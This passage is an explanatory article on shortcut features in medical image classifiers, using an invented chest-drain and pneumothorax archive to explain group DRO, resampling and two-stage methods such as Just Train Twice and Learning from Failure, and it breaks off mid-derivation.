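# Removing shortcut features from diagnostic models without group labels

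## Groups, shortcuts and the missing labels

A diagnostic classifier is a model that takes a medical image and returns a score for how likely a given disease is. Developers fit it to thousands of past images, each labeled for whether the disease was present, and the model learns to use anything in the image that correlates with the label. Some of these features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease. Examples in hospital data include the noise pattern of one scanner, a ruler laid beside a skin lesion, and a tube that a surgeon inserted after the diagnosis. Other names for much the same thing are "spurious attribute", "confounder" and "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain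 that the research communities behind these terms mostly cite only their own work.

A model that relies on a shortcut does well as long as the shortcut and the disease appear together, and fails on patients for whom they do not. Developers can correct for the shortcut during training if somebody has recorded which images contain it, but usually nobody has. Two-stage methods try to correct for it without that record. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the simplest, in which developers train a first model, collect the training images it gets wrong, and give those images more weight when training a second model.

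The starting point for all of this is standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fits a model by minimising its average loss over all training cases:

$$\bar{L}(\theta)=\frac{L_1(\theta)+L_2(\theta)+\dots+L_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on image $i$, a penalty that grows as the model's score for that image moves away from the true label. Every image counts equally, so a kind of image that makes up 2% of the data has a 2% weight in the average, however badly the model does on it.

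### Four groups of chest radiographs

The running example is an invented archive of 10,000 chest radiographs. The disease is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is often clearly visible on the image. The drain is the shortcut. A group is all the cases with the same label and the same shortcut value, so there are four groups.

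| Group | Images | Share | The drain rule is | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 800 | 8.0% | right | aligned |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 200 | 2.0% | wrong | conflicting |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 180 | 1.8% | wrong | conflicting |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 8,820 | 88.2% | right | aligned |

In aligned cases the shortcut points to the right label, and in conflicting cases it points to the wrong one. A model that learned only "drain means disease" would be right in 9,620 of the 10,000 cases, or 96.2%, and wrong in every case in the two conflicting groups. Answering "no pneumothorax" every time would give 90%, so average accuracy is not much of a guide here. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, is zero for the drain rule.

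Medical papers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random diseased case receives a higher score than a random healthy one. Ties count half, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between positive and negative, which is one reason Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) chose it in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. But it does not expose the shortcut either. The drain rule has an AUROC of 0.89 on the running example, compared with the 0.839 that Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) obtained for pneumothorax with a real model on real images in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. The shortcut becomes visible only when AUROC is calculated separately for each type of case. It is 1 among the aligned cases and 0 among the conflicting ones, where every healthy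 patient has a drain and no diseased patient does. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, report these two figures separately for their pneumothorax models.

The 200 undrained pneumothoraces matter more than their number suggests. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) point out that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. The drain rule detects the 800 patients doctors have already diagnosed but misses all 200 who still need treatment. It would therefore be useless to a hospital that wants software to catch overlooked cases, which is the use Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) tested their detector for in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*. In the other conflicting group,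 images with a drain but no pneumothorax, the rule produces false alarms. These images arise when the lung has re-expanded but the tube is still in, or when doctors placed the tube to remove fluid.

The example's proportions for diseased patients are realistic enough. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in their test set, and found that a trained model did much worse on images without drains. Their test set came from NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health. Pedersen and colleagues counted a lower share, 63%, in the collection's own test split. The example may include too few drains among patients without pneumothorax. It assumes 2%, whereas automatic labels mark a drain in 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax, or 46%, though it is unclear how reliable those labels are.

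### What developers would do with group labels

Group labels are annotations that say which group each case belongs to. The diagnosis is on file anyway, so what is missing in practice is a record of whether the drain is there. With that record, a developer can replace the average loss by the loss of the worst-off group. This is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks:

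$$L_{\text{group DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\,\bar{L}_g(\theta),\qquad \bar{L}_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}L_i(\theta)$$

Here $\bar{L}_g$ is the average loss within group $g$, which has $n_g$ members, and training minimises the largest of these averages. In the running example, with the share of wrong answers as the loss, the drain rule has an average loss of 3.8% but a loss of 100% in its worst group. A model that uses the lung instead of the drain, and is wrong on 10% of every group, has a loss of 10% on both measures. Standard training therefore favours the drain rule, while group DRO favours the model that uses the lung. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it during training when that group's loss is high. The finished model needs no group label for a new patient.

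Sagawa and colleagues' main finding is that group DRO can fail to improve on standard training when a large network fits every training case perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, so the new objective has almost nothing left to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, standard training and group DRO both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on test images. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept the networks from memorising the training set, group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%. Group DRO's gain came with a loss of about two points in average accuracy.

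Resampling is the simpler remedy. The developer changes how often each case appears in training until all groups carry equal weight. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write the resulting objective, for $k$ groups, as an average of group averages:

$$L_{\text{resampling}}(\theta)=\frac{\bar{L}_1(\theta)+\dots+\bar{L}_k(\theta)}{k}$$

In the running example, each image from the smallest group would appear 49 times as often as an image from the largest. Half of the patients with a drain would then have a pneumothorax, as would half of those without a drain, so the drain would no longer help predict the diagnosis. The drain rule's loss would rise to 50%. A developer can also balance the groups by keeping only 180 images from each, 720 in all, and discarding the other 9,280.

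Discarding examples works well even though it shrinks the training set. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the options on two image and two text benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for standard training, 78.4% for reweighted sampling, 78.8% for discarding and 80.5% for group DRO, whose lead came largely from one of the text benchmarks. Discarding was also by far the fastest. Repetition and discarding have different effects in large networks, however. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making the network larger increased worst-group error under reweighting and reduced it under discarding. None of these methods can help a group with no examples. If the archive held no undrained pneumothorax, there would be nothing to repeat and no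 loss to measure.

### Why the record does not exist

Chest drains are easy to label, but the labels are still scarce. For NIH-CXR14, a radiologist had marked whether drains were present in 1,592 images. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues had two team members without medical training study annotation guidelines and label 3,709 more, all from images labelled as pneumothorax. The group "drain, no pneumothorax" therefore still could not be identified, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) had to exclude the collection's pneumothorax-negative images from its drain analysis. CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest radiographs from Stanford, also came without drain labels. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two data science students labelled its images until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with drains.

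One way to reduce the labelling work is to train a drain detector on the labelled images and run it on the rest. Kina and Petersen did this for CheXpert with a detector that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the images with the most extreme scores. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a better detector for NIH-CXR14, with 97.1% accuracy, but still warns of noise in the labels. Even a low error rate can badly contaminate a small group. In the running example, a detector that wrongly found a drain in 3% of the 8,820 images with neither disease nor drain would add about 265 false members to a group of 180. Automatic labels can also miss drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five NIH-CXR14 images without pneumothorax and found a drain in three that the automatic labels had marked as drain-free. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the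 finding makes the 46% above doubtful.

The cost of labelling is a problem only for artefacts that somebody has thought of. The radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team noticed the drains while reviewing pneumothoraces that a finished model had missed. The same paper argues that a list drawn up in advance can contain only what its author knows to look for. New treatments also leave new traces, which make old lists obsolete. Even when attributes are recorded, they may be the wrong ones. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex than for the other. Balancing the data by sex did not help. The difference came from chest drains and heart monitor wires, which men and women in the data had in different proportions, and it vanished once researchers balanced the test images for these.

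A longer list of artefacts would not solve the problem either. Ten yes-or-no artefacts and the diagnosis together make 2,048 groups, which average fewer than five images each in an archive of 10,000. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) make this point about natural data in general, and add that privacy rules can make sensitive attributes unavailable even when they exist.

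Public collections vary in whether they identify the scanner, even though the machine can write its own name into the file. Pedersen and colleagues could compare two scanner manufacturers in PadChest, a Spanish collection, but give no such breakdown for NIH-CXR14. The manufacturer's name also doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor. In PadChest, images from one of the two makers carry a letter "R" in the corner, so a difference between the makers could come from the sensor or from the letter. Halimi and colleagues, in work still under review, instead grouped chest radiographs without using metadata, by how their signal divides between coarse and fine detail. AUROC varied more between the resulting clusters than between random clusters of the same size and disease mix, at times almost twice as much. Whatever separates those clusters affects the model's performance, and routine metadata may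 not record it.

### Three meanings of "without group labels"

Methods said to work without group labels differ in which parts of the data lack those labels. Developers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the length of training, and a test set for the final measurement. Group labels can be missing from one, two or all three sets.

In the mildest case, group labels are missing only from the training set. *Just Train Twice* trains a model for robustness without these labels, but Liu and colleagues tune the method on a small validation set that has them, and its results depend heavily on that set. In the running example, someone would have to check perhaps a thousand images for drains instead of ten thousand.

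Under a stricter reading, developers have no group labels for validation either. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, test their two-stage method both with group labels for validation and with "no group annotations", while Tsirigotis and colleagues work only under the stricter condition. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, classify earlier methods by the same distinction and place their own among those that use no group labels in training or validation. All three papers still report worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, which requires group labels, so even methods developed without the labels are tested with them.

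A hospital with an ordinary archive has no group labels in its training, validation or test sets. It can run any method that needs no labels for training or validation, but it cannot tell from its own data whether worst-group accuracy went up or down. How serious that is depends on whether anyone suspects the shortcut. If someone suspects drains, a few days of looking at images will produce a labelled test set, as the two students showed with CheXpert. If nobody has noticed the artefact, nobody knows what to label, and published results on benchmarks with known groups are the only evidence that a method might work.

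## How a diagnostic model learns the scanner or the device

Artefacts come to predict disease in a few recurring ways, so a hospital that does not know which artefacts its archive contains can still make an informed guess. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts. Most of these result from ordinary decisions by medical staff or by the people who assembled the data.

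### How an artefact comes to predict a disease

Chest drains appear in images because doctors use them to treat diagnosed pneumothorax, and this happens at every hospital that treats the condition this way. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model relying on such common practices may work well at other hospitals but still have little clinical use, because it can miss untreated patients.

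The choice of machine can also depend on how ill the patient is. Staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so traces of a portable machine predict serious illness. Even among portable images at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 41.1% of those from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive held the emergency images in inverted colours with a distinctive text label. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the inverted colours only later, when they looked through the images.

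Pooling data from several places gives a model a third way to learn the scanner or device. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs but in only 1.2% of those in NIH-CXR14, so anything that identifies the hospital also predicts pneumonia. Part of this gap probably exists because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker. Part may also come from its labels, which counted pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. In the worst case, all the diseased patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that this happened with many early COVID-19 datasets.

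A model can learn a shortcut even when all the scans come from one machine. Sensors wear out and software changes, so if a clinic scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, the state of the machine will predict the diagnosis. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) raise this risk for studies that enrol their groups one after the other, in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*.

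Clinicians also leave marks on purpose. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma may outline the mole in ink before removing it, or lay a ruler beside it to record its size. The ink or ruler in the image then indicates the dermatologist's suspicion. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists rulers, drains and laterality markers (the "L" or "R" that shows which side of the body is which) among the visible artefacts that models have relied on in earlier work. In the COVID-19 data, many of the positive images came from figures in scientific publications, and some had arrows on them, while the negative images had none.

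### Why a low average loss requires the artefact

Most classifiers train on the logarithmic loss. If the model gives an image the probability $p$ of disease, the loss is $-\log p$ when the patient has the disease and $-\log(1-p)$ when the patient does not. Suppose that a share $q$ of all images with the same visible features show diseased patients. The model has to give all of them the same score, and their average loss is

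$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p=q$. The best possible score for an image is therefore the true share of disease among images that look like it, including in whether they show a drain.

Bayes' rule shows how much the drain changes that share. Write $D$ for pneumothorax, $H$ for no pneumothorax, $s$ for what the model finds in the lung and $a$ for whether there is a drain. If the lung finding and the drain are independent among diseased patients, and also among healthy ones, then

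$$\frac{P(D\mid s,a)}{P(H\mid s,a)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(s\mid D)}{P(s\mid H)}\times\frac{P(a\mid D)}{P(a\mid H)}.$$

In the running example, 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, so the first factor is 1/9. A drain is present in 80% of patients with the disease and 2% of those without it, so the last factor is 40 for an image with a drain and about 0.2 for one without. Ignoring the lung, the probability of disease is 82% with a drain and 2.2% without.

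Suppose the model now detects the air around the lung in 90% of pneumothoraces and wrongly reports it in 10% of healthy patients, whether or not the patient has a drain. Detecting air then multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by 9, and not detecting it divides them by 9.

| Lung finding | Drain | Diseased, of all such images | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | yes | 720 of 738 | 97.6% |
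| absent | yes | 80 of 242 | 33.1% |
| present | no | 180 of 1,062 | 16.9% |
| absent | no | 20 of 7,958 | 0.3% |

The same finding in the lung gets a score of 98% with a drain and 17% without one. At a cut-off of 50%, the best possible predictor on this data misses all 200 undrained pneumothoraces, although it detects the air in 180 of them. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would catch those 180 but also raise a false alarm for all 180 healthy patients with a drain.

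Training moves towards this predictor because it lowers the average loss. A model that gives everyone a score of 10% has an average loss of 0.325. Using only the lung finding reduces it to 0.179, and using only the drain reduces it to 0.143, so the drain is the better single feature. Using both reduces it to 0.086. A developer who wants a model that doesn't use the drain must therefore accept about twice the average loss of the best available model.

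Balancing the groups works because it sets the last factor to 1, while prevalence recalibration aims to correct the scores. The drain would also add nothing if the lung finding were always right, because that finding alone would be enough to diagnose every case. How strongly a model uses an artefact therefore depends on how hard the disease is to see.

Zech and colleagues ranked pooled test images from Mount Sinai and NIH only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, and obtained an AUROC of 0.861. Their network, which used the images themselves, reached 0.931 on the pooled set. Within each hospital, where the hospital's identity cannot help rank patients, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

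Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* that a fully autonomous system can benefit from using such information. But if the model's score already reflects the patient's age or the urgency of the order, a radiologist who combines the score with the patient's history unknowingly counts that evidence twice. The researchers simulated this by combining an image model with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a single model trained on both together.

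### Why the artefact often comes first

Bayes' rule describes where training should end up, but not the order in which a network learns its features. Networks tend to fit easily extracted features first, a tendency called simplicity bias. For example, a drain is a long, bright line with sharp edges, while a pneumothorax may be visible only as a faint edge near the ribs, which a network has to distinguish from the ribs and from folds of skin.

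A simplified model makes the mechanism easier to follow. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each parameter a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss. If the model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, the pull on the weight of feature $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, $p_i$ is the current prediction, and $x_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $j$ in image $i$. In the running example, let the model start by predicting 10% for everyone. If both features were available at full strength, the pull would be 0.070 for the drain and 0.072 for the lung finding, and the model would learn them at about the same speed.

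Early in training, however, the network has no good detector for the lung finding. Suppose its features register the air around the lung a fifth as strongly as they register a drain. The gradient for the weight on the lung feature is then a fifth as large, and each change in that weight moves the prediction a fifth as far. The lung finding's influence on the score therefore grows about 25 times more slowly at first than it would if the features registered the air as strongly as the drain.

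Learning the drain also weakens the training signal for the lung finding. Once the model predicts an 82% chance of pneumothorax for patients with a drain and 2.2% for the rest, cases where the drain and the diagnosis agree have small errors and contribute little to further training. Even at full strength, the pull towards the lung finding is now 0.027 instead of 0.072. Most of the remaining pull comes from pneumothoraces without a drain, which make up 2% of the archive. Two-stage methods depend on the network learning the drain first, because a network stopped early will then make most of its mistakes on cases where the drain suggests the wrong diagnosis.

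The medical evidence for simplicity bias is mostly indirect. Bender and colleagues studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. Their networks identified the device with an AUROC of 1.0 but detected disease with an AUROC of only about 0.77, and they argue from this gap that the device is easier to learn. In the trained disease models, the early layers carried more information about the device than about the patient's health, whether or not device and disease were correlated in training. Badgeley and colleagues similarly found that, before any training on fractures, the scanner explained more of the variation between hip radiographs than any other variable.

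These results show that the scanner is easy to detect, but establishing whether a disease model learns the scanner before the disease would require measurements at successive points during training. The model may learn the disease first when the disease is conspicuous and the artefact is subtle, as with a completely collapsed lung and a faint difference in sensor noise.

### Evidence that models can read the artefact

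*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to decode the scanner or hospital from a model's features does not show that the model uses that information for diagnosis. Researchers check whether the information is present by training a second model to identify the scanner, hospital or department from the features. To test whether a disease model relies on it, they have to change the artefact, or its relation to the disease, and see whether the diagnoses change.

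Researchers have shown many times that a network can learn to tell which hospital a radiograph came from. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs (99.95%). Covering the corner markers would not have prevented this. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

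Badgeley and colleagues tried to predict 20 variables from hip radiographs: fracture, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. All 20 were predictable to some degree. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. It was 0.78 for fracture, the only variable a radiologist would be looking for.

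The photoacoustic study is a harder test because all its devices were of the same commercial model. Bender and colleagues first tried to remove the differences between them by filling in the signals of broken sensors, reducing a ring-shaped noise pattern and aligning the depth of the skin. A network could still perfectly distinguish the two devices used on patients. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. But the two devices were different versions of that model, so the result may overstate how much two identical machines would differ.

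Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, asked whether a dataset contains a shortcut. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest radiographs into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. Since no image showed any disease, networks trained to separate the halves could rely only on that alteration. On COVIDx, a widely used public collection, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19-positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had trained on a case of COVID-19. On three COVID-19 datasets assembled by medical professionals, the values were between 0.45 and 0.56. Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, including the lung, so developers cannot crop them out as they could a marker in the corner.

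### Evidence that models rely on it

The most convincing studies change the correlation between artefact and disease and keep everything else the same. Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. They tested each network on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana, whose images were not used in training.

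| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the higher the network scored on new images from the same hospitals. The network trained on balanced data scored lowest on those images and highest on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the increase at the training hospitals is far too large to be chance.

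Bender and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They measured the link between device and disease with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no correlation and 1 or −1 when the device determines the label. A model trained on data with a phi of −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, and got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. A model trained on data with a phi of 0 performed about equally well at every test correlation. Bias was already measurable at a phi of 0.25, and when the correlation was perfect, the model's predictions depended only on the device. For comparison, drain and pneumothorax in the running example have a phi of 0.79.

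Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set but not the training data. They paired each fracture with a patient who had none, matching the pairs more closely in each successive test. The AUROC was 0.77 with random matching and 0.76 with matching on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when patients were also matched on weight, pain and recent falls. After further matching on scanner, department and other hospital variables it was 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Almost all of the model's apparent ability to detect fractures came from the circumstances of the examination.

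This result may not apply to every fracture model. The same researchers repeated the test on an Australian hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had twice as many training images and four times the fracture rate, and it used close-ups of the hip at a much higher resolution. The Mount Sinai model used images reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, which can hide a fine fracture line. This fits the Bayes argument, since an artefact adds little when the disease is clearly visible. However, the Australian data recorded fewer variables, so the matching was less strict.

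The COVID-19 datasets are an extreme case of the same formula. When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, the last factor is infinite or zero, and a model can score perfectly without using any information from the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues recreated such a dataset with 408 positive images, mostly from publications and websites, and negative images from NIH-CXR14. The networks they trained on it lost half their predictive performance on data from Spain. Moving a laterality marker from a positive image to a negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

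A drop in performance at another hospital can have causes other than shortcuts, and the researchers checked two of them. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in their images. They also warn that the test in Spain may have been too easy. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data much as they did in the training data, so relying on position still worked there.

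Data of this kind are also a problem for two-stage methods. If source and label coincide completely, there are no cases where the two conflict, and a first model that has learned the source makes no mistakes for a second model to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues provide weaker evidence of reliance. A network trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on COVIDx test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three other collections. They trained another network on data from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group that had collected its positive and negative patients in the same hospitals over the same months. That network scored 0.78 on Henry Ford test data and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections. The COVIDx network clearly depended on something specific to COVIDx. Contrast and sharpness are likely causes, but the researchers did not vary them separately in that network, and markers or text could also have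 contributed.

The pneumothorax results of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also have more than one possible explanation. Their model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. We would expect these results from a model that relies on drains. But a pneumothorax that needs no drain may also be smaller and harder to see, and the researchers mention that the labels were more reliable for the drained cases. The comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the drain.

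### Why frozen encoders do not remove the problem

Many developers now start with a foundation encoder, a network that others have already trained on a large collection of images, instead of training a whole network for each disease. They leave the encoder's parameters unchanged, or "frozen", and use it to convert each radiograph into a list of numbers. They then train only a small classifier, called a head, on those numbers. According to *CANDOR* (2026), this is common in medical imaging because labelled cases are scarce and one encoder can be used for many findings.

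A model with a frozen encoder can still learn a shortcut through its head. The encoder was not trained on the hospital's labels, so it cannot have learned that drains go with pneumothorax there, but the head is trained on those labels, usually by minimising the same average loss. If the encoder's output contains information about the drain, the calculation with Bayes' rule applies to the head exactly as it does to a complete network. Freezing may even make the problem worse when the encoder represents the drain well and the lung edge badly, because training can no longer improve the representation of the lung.

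Two of the studies above included frozen encoders. The hip fracture model of Badgeley and colleagues was a simple classifier on top of a frozen network trained on everyday photographs. It used only the ten main directions in which the images varied, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Keeping only those ten probably discarded part of the fracture signal but preserved the scanner signal, so the study may make frozen encoders look worse than they have to be. DeGrave and colleagues trained a similar classifier on 1,024 frozen features and found that it lost as much performance on new data as their full networks did.

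Both encoders are old, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. Cajas and colleagues used 13 detection methods to look for traces of the patient's sex, age and race in seven encoders, including RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest radiographs. Three of the methods gave positive results even on artificial data that contained no such traces. Of the other ten, three to five gave a positive result on radiographs from CheXpert, and two or three did on a second collection. These results modestly support the claim that the information is present, but they concern patients' traits rather than scanners or drains.

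In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether two chest X-ray foundation models rely on shortcuts by using an image generator to add a disease to normal radiographs. Adding one disease also raised the scores for others. In one model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The other, Ark+, was less affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every disease. Some of these increases may be justified, because the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. The experiment also tested other diseases as shortcuts, so it provides little evidence about devices.

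Whether training more of the encoder makes a model more prone to shortcuts depends on which features the training encourages it to keep. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that updating more layers does not necessarily increase a model's tendency to use shortcuts. It also reports that traces of the acquisition process in foundation models can be substantial, but that developers can change them.

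According to *CANDOR*, developers usually choose an encoder by training a head on each candidate and keeping the encoder whose head has the highest AUROC. This method can favor encoders that capture shortcuts. In an archive where drains accompany most pneumothoraces, an encoder that clearly represents drains has an advantage, because the presence of a drain alone predicts pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.89.

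## The first stage: a biased model and the cases it gets wrong

A network that follows the drain rule is a poor diagnostic model, but its mistakes are useful because they are exactly the 380 conflicting cases in the running example. A developer can find those cases by comparing the network's answers with the diagnoses on file, without recording which patients have a drain. In the first stage of a two-stage method, developers train such a network on purpose. It is called the identification model, and developers discard it after using it to pick out cases for the second stage.

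### Stopping the training early

In Just Train Twice (JTT), the identification model is an ordinary network whose training ends early. The developer runs standard training on all the images for $T$ steps, usually counted in epochs, or passes through the training set. The developer then applies the network to the same images and takes the more probable label as its answer $\hat{y}_i$ for image $i$. The error set $E$ contains every image for which this answer differs from the recorded label $y_i$:

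$$E=\{\,i:\hat{y}_i\neq y_i\,\}.$$

Liu and colleagues mostly gave the identification model the same architecture and settings as the final model, so the main difference is that the identification model's training stops early. The running example shows why the timing matters. The table shows a network at five simplified stages of training, with a cut-off of 50% between the two answers.

| What the network has learned | Error set | Conflicting share | Undrained pneumothoraces in it | Healthy patients with drains in it |
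|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random answers) | 5,000 | 3.8% | 100 of 200 | 90 of 180 |
| that pneumothorax is rare | 1,000 | 20% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 180 |
| the drain | 380 | 100% | 200 of 200 | 180 of 180 |
| the drain and the lung finding | 298 | 73% | 200 of 200 | 18 of 180 |
| every training image by heart | 0 | – | 0 of 200 | 0 of 180 |

An untrained network classifies at random, so its error set is a random half of the archive. Next it may learn that only 10% of patients have a pneumothorax. It then gives everyone a score of about 10% and misses all 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 of which have a drain. The error set is exactly right only when the network has learned the drain and nothing else. If it also uses the lung finding, with the detection rates assumed earlier, it correctly classifies most healthy patients with drains as negative, so they drop out of the error set. A network that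 has memorised the training images makes no mistakes on them, so its error set is empty.

The window also exists in real networks, though their stages are less distinct. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high for values between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. They settled on 60 epochs for Waterbirds, one for CelebA and two for each of their text datasets. A setting in epochs doesn't transfer well to a new archive, because an epoch contains more updates when the dataset is larger. With their batch sizes, 60 epochs on Waterbirds are about 4,500 updates, and one epoch on CelebA is about 1,270.

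To stop training early, a developer also needs access to the training process. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that methods based on misclassified training cases fail on a finished model with close to 100% training accuracy, because there are too few errors to collect. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier therefore often cannot get a useful error set from it, even if it has the training images.

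### Biasing the loss instead

In *Learning from Failure* (LfF), Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) made the first model biased by changing its loss. They began by measuring the loss on aligned and conflicting cases separately throughout training. One of their datasets was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, almost all of them in the typical colour for that digit. The loss on aligned cases quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting cases first rose, and began to fall only when the aligned cases were almost perfectly fitted.

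This pattern depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the label. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were uncorrelated if its training data were biased, and 96.4% if they were unbiased. When colour was the label and digit the potential shortcut, accuracy was 99.97% after biased training and 100% after unbiased training, and the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. A correlated feature that is harder to learn than the disease therefore does little harm, but it also can't be detected from the first model's errors. In medical data, the difficult cases are those in between, where a network learns the artefact and the disease at similar speeds.

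To strengthen the early preference for the shortcut, Nam and colleagues train the biased model with generalised cross-entropy:

$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary logarithmic loss, $-\log p$. The difference lies in the gradient, which determines how strongly each case changes the parameters $\theta$:

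$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial\theta}$$

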